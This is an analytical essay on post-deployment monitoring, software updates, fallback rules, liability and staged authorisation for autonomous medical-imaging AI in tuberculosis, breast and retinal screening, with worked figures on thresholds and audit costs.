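The model's probabilities are usually too confident, so they need correcting first. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool called MOVAL. On images with known answers, MOVAL adjusts the probabilities separately for each class of image until the estimated accuracy matches the real accuracy. It then applies the same adjustment to new images without answers.

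On classification tasks, which included skin lesions, MOVAL's estimates of sensitivity were wrong by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for the best existing method. An error of this size could still make software with a sensitivity of 66% look as if it had 82%. MOVAL's estimates of overall accuracy were better, with an average error of 3 points, but when most people are healthy, overall accuracy can be high even if the software misses a large share of cases.

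MOVAL works best when the images change but the patients do not, as when a hospital replaces a scanner. A tuberculosis van that moves to another district does not meet this condition, because its patients change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images without assumptions linking the old data to the new. They recommend testing the AI on a small sample with known answers when its estimated accuracy falls below an acceptable level, when different ways of calculating confidence disagree, or when the apparent share of people with disease changes markedly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that most methods assume the source of a change is known, although a new population and poor data can arrive together.

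A second program can provide a partly independent check. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran several other models alongside a product that looks for bleeding in head scans, and used the models' outputs to judge how far to trust each of the product's results. The method, which they tested on 2,919 scans, needs no access to the product's inner workings. In a clinic without experts, a nurse could send people for a laboratory test when the programs disagreed. But two programs trained on similar images may make the same mistake, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that using one model's answers as a substitute for the truth can spread its biases.

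All these signals are best used to decide where to spend money on laboratory tests. Dolin and colleagues recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a fall in performance, using as few labelled cases as possible. A programme could follow this by monitoring every clinic automatically and giving laboratory tests first to cleared people at the clinics whose data have changed.

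### Fixed test images and software updates

A clinic can also run the same set of test images through the software every month. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a paper on quality control, recommends that manufacturers supply reference images, expected results, and limits on how far results may differ after installation or an upgrade. A nurse could run the set without knowing how to interpret the images, and a mismatch would reveal a damaged installation, an unannounced update or a changed threshold. The test does not involve the clinic's own camera, operator or patients, so it would not have detected the problem with the Scottish machines.

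Updates need a fuller test because a better version of the software can make a tuberculosis programme's results worse. Codlin and colleagues compared versions of Lunit's software using X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. Qin and colleagues modelled an update to CAD4TB for 20,000 people in Dhaka, assuming 19% had the disease. The table shows what happens in each case if the clinic keeps its old threshold.

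| Update | Threshold | Sensitivity | People sent for a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit 3.1 to 3.9 | 0.217 (scale 0–1) | 90% to 96% | 1,568 to 2,138 |
| CAD4TB 6 to 7 | 60 (scale 0–100) | 92% to 88% | about 11,400 to 9,000 |

The Lunit update would be hard to overlook because the laboratory would suddenly have 36% more work. It would run 570 more tests and find 17 more cases. The CAD4TB update is more dangerous because it would look like an improvement. The laboratory would have less work and a larger share of its tests would be positive, but the software would miss about 150 more people. Yet version 7 was clearly the better program, with a specificity of 73% rather than 61% when both versions were set to 90% sensitivity. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, called for users to be cautious and authorities to regulate because of such threshold changes.

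A programme can find a reasonable new threshold without knowing who is ill by running its stored X-rays through both versions and choosing the threshold at which the new version flags the same share of people as the old one. With Lunit, the threshold that restored 90% sensitivity flagged only 4% more people than the old version had. This method is safe only if the new version separates ill people from healthy people at least as well as the old one, which an independent test on stored images can establish. Qin and colleagues want an independent centre to test each new version quickly. Codlin and colleagues think programmes are unlikely to run two versions side by side themselves, so the manufacturer or the health ministry should do it for them.

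Predetermined change control plans must already cover data collection, retraining and monitoring in use, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). MedDeviceGuide, a guide for manufacturers, also discusses criteria for going back to an earlier version. For an autonomous reader, the plan should also state a new threshold for each update and let a clinic refuse the update until someone has checked that threshold on local images.

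### Automatic fallback

Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, is the most developed public example of automatic fallback. It returns a site to full radiologist reading when a signal moves outside set limits. Vara says ATMON sets and monitors the operating point at each screening site, and tracks system health, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recall rates, and changes to the mammography machines.

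ATMON would probably detect a change as large as the one in Scotland within days. A slow rise in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. At a site that screens 20,000 women a year, where the software clears 57% of mammograms and the rates match PRAIM's, screening would find about 134 cancers a year, and chance alone could easily move this by 20 in either direction. Radiologists would have found only about two cancers a year among the mammograms the software cleared, so a rise from two missed cancers to four would not show in the detection rate. It might show in interval cancers, but these take up to two years to appear and would be few at any one site.

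ATMON also depends on experts for much of its data. *Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice* (Byng, 2022) describes an earlier version of Vara's monitoring, which collected data on screen-detected cancers and recalls from six German screening units over nine months. Both counts come from radiologists' decisions and the tests that follow. Vara's announcements of the certificate give neither the limits that trigger a return to full reading nor how often a site has crossed one.

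Falling back on radiologists works only while enough of them remain. If software clears 57% of mammograms, radiologists at a site that returns to full reading must read 2.3 times as many examinations as before. A hospital that has cut its staff to save money can't do this. A screening programme should therefore have to keep, or share with other sites, enough radiologists to take over, and should practise the switch before it is needed.

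### When the alternative is no service

Stopping the software in a clinic without a radiologist takes away the only reading patients get, and any rule for stopping it must account for that loss. Suppose a clinic examines 5,000 people a year, 5% of whom have the disease, and an alarm suggests that sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%. A four-week pause affects about 385 people, including 19 with the disease. It delays the diagnoses the software would have made, about 10 if the alarm is correct and about 15 if it is false.

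The case for stopping rests mainly on the harm to people whom the software wrongly clears. Someone with a cough who receives a normal result may wait longer before seeking help than someone who was never tested. Let *h* be this harm as a share of the benefit of finding a case, and *w*, as before, the harm of a false alarm. The software does more good than no reading if

sensitivity × *p* > *w* × (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) + *h* × (1 − sensitivity) × *p*

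With *p* at 5%, specificity at 91% and *w* at 0.1, the software is worth keeping in use if its sensitivity exceeds 17%, assuming false reassurance does no harm (*h* = 0). The minimum rises to 34% if *h* is 0.25 and 45% if *h* is 0.5. These minimums are for a temporary emergency and are not certification standards, since a worse alternative does not justify running a badly faulty program for months.

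While the manufacturer investigates an alarm, a clinic can avoid most of the harm from false reassurance by no longer using the software to clear people. The software can still send people with high scores to the laboratory. Staff tell everyone else that the test gave no reliable result, and they test those with symptoms or send their images to a remote reader. The clinic could also reinstall the previous version or, if the laboratory has capacity, lower the score threshold for referral. Switching the software off entirely makes sense if false positives are overwhelming the laboratory or if the fault will take only a day or two to fix.

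False alarms from the monitoring system also do more harm where there is no radiologist. If a site monitors five independent signals and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every week, it will have between two and three false alarms a year on average. In German breast screening, a false alarm means extra work for radiologists, but in a tuberculosis van it could mean cancelled screening. A first alarm in the van should therefore lead to laboratory tests of people the software has cleared, and staff should stop using the software only if those tests or a clear equipment fault confirm the problem. Someone outside the clinic must have the authority and the money to order the tests.

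### Who answers for a missed case

The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnostic errors. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, describe this as exceptional, since most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with doctors. The paper calls professionals "liability sinks" when they must answer for AI decisions they have limited control over. A nurse who can't read the retinal photograph has even less control over the diagnosis than a doctor does.

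Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to prevent errors only if the errors are discovered. Suppose a manufacturer owes $100,000 for each missed case that is traced to its software, but only one in 200 is traced. It pays an average of $500 per missed case, which may be less than the cost of preventing one. Auditing patients the software cleared would therefore strengthen the manufacturer's incentive as well as measure accuracy, because it would find errors that no patient would have reported.

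Each party should be liable for what it controls. The manufacturer should be liable for the software's reading and for any threshold it recommends. A ministry that raises the threshold because its laboratory is overloaded should be liable for the cases missed as a result. The clinic should be liable for taking the image properly and for following up people the software flags or can't assess. The parties need to agree on this by contract in advance, or each will be able to blame another after a missed diagnosis.

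A clinic can carry out some of its duties without a specialist. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director, and to notify the college's registry when they start using an AI device. A nurse or manager could do the same in a small clinic. Other schemes depend on an expert being present. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality registry*, the American registry, Assess-AI, collects radiologists' reports alongside the software's results. A clinic without a radiologist has no such reports to send.

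To question a result, patients need to know that software read their image. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), from HSSIB, a British patient-safety investigator, calls for clear information about how health services use AI and easy ways for patients to raise concerns. A printed result could name the product and version, list the diseases it does not look for, and tell the patient to return if symptoms continue.

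The clinic or manufacturer must also keep the image long enough for someone to re-examine it. The FAMOS platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and its investigators lost part of the monitoring results from one site because they extracted the data too late. Tuberculosis or eye disease may go undetected for months or years. Even with the image, few patients in a poor district can afford to sue a foreign company. A compensation fund that pays without proof of fault would suit them better, and manufacturers could finance it through a small charge on each examination.

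### Linking wider use to audit results

The British commission has proposed staged authorisation, which could make a product's spread depend on audit findings. Stanford HAI's *When AI Reads Medical Images* (2020) describes a similar, earlier proposal by the radiologists David Larson and Curtis Langlotz for four phases of testing: on a small set of images, in simulated clinical conditions, in a real clinic, and over time in routine use. They would make the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that performance at each new site closely matches earlier results.

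For tuberculosis software in clinics without radiologists, a regulator could set stages like these, again assuming that each clinic clears 4,500 people a year:

| Stage | Clinics | Cleared people tested | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Everyone, until each clinic has tested 600 | 3,000 |
| Second | 50 | 1 in 10 | 22,500 a year |
| Routine use | 500 | 1 in 50, and more after an alarm | 45,000 a year |

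The first stage would expose a serious failure before many people were at risk. The second would be large enough to confirm a rate below 1 in 1,000 if the true rate was about half that. If the second stage found 30 cases, or 1.3 per 1,000, the regulator could hold the product at 50 clinics until the manufacturer lowered the threshold or corrected the fault. In routine use, each clinic would test only about 90 cleared people a year, too few to judge a clinic on its own results, so automatic monitoring would have to direct extra tests to the clinics that needed them.

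If a laboratory test costs $10, the audit adds about $0.90 to each examination in the second stage and $0.18 in routine use. Manufacturers have the strongest reason to pay, since wider use brings them sales, but they should not choose the patients or run the tests. They could pay a fee to an independent laboratory or public body that does both. In countries where the fee would make the software too expensive, the agencies that already buy it could cover the audit as part of the price.

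Insurers and ministries can also make payment depend on testing. Moscow's compulsory health insurance system began paying for mammograms to be read with Celsus software in January 2023, after the software's fifth calibration test, according to *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*. Radiologists there still used the software alongside their own judgment, and disagreed with it in 21% of the 8,406 responses they submitted. A ministry buying an autonomous reader will get no such responses, so its contract should withhold part of the payment until laboratory results arrive for patients the software cleared.
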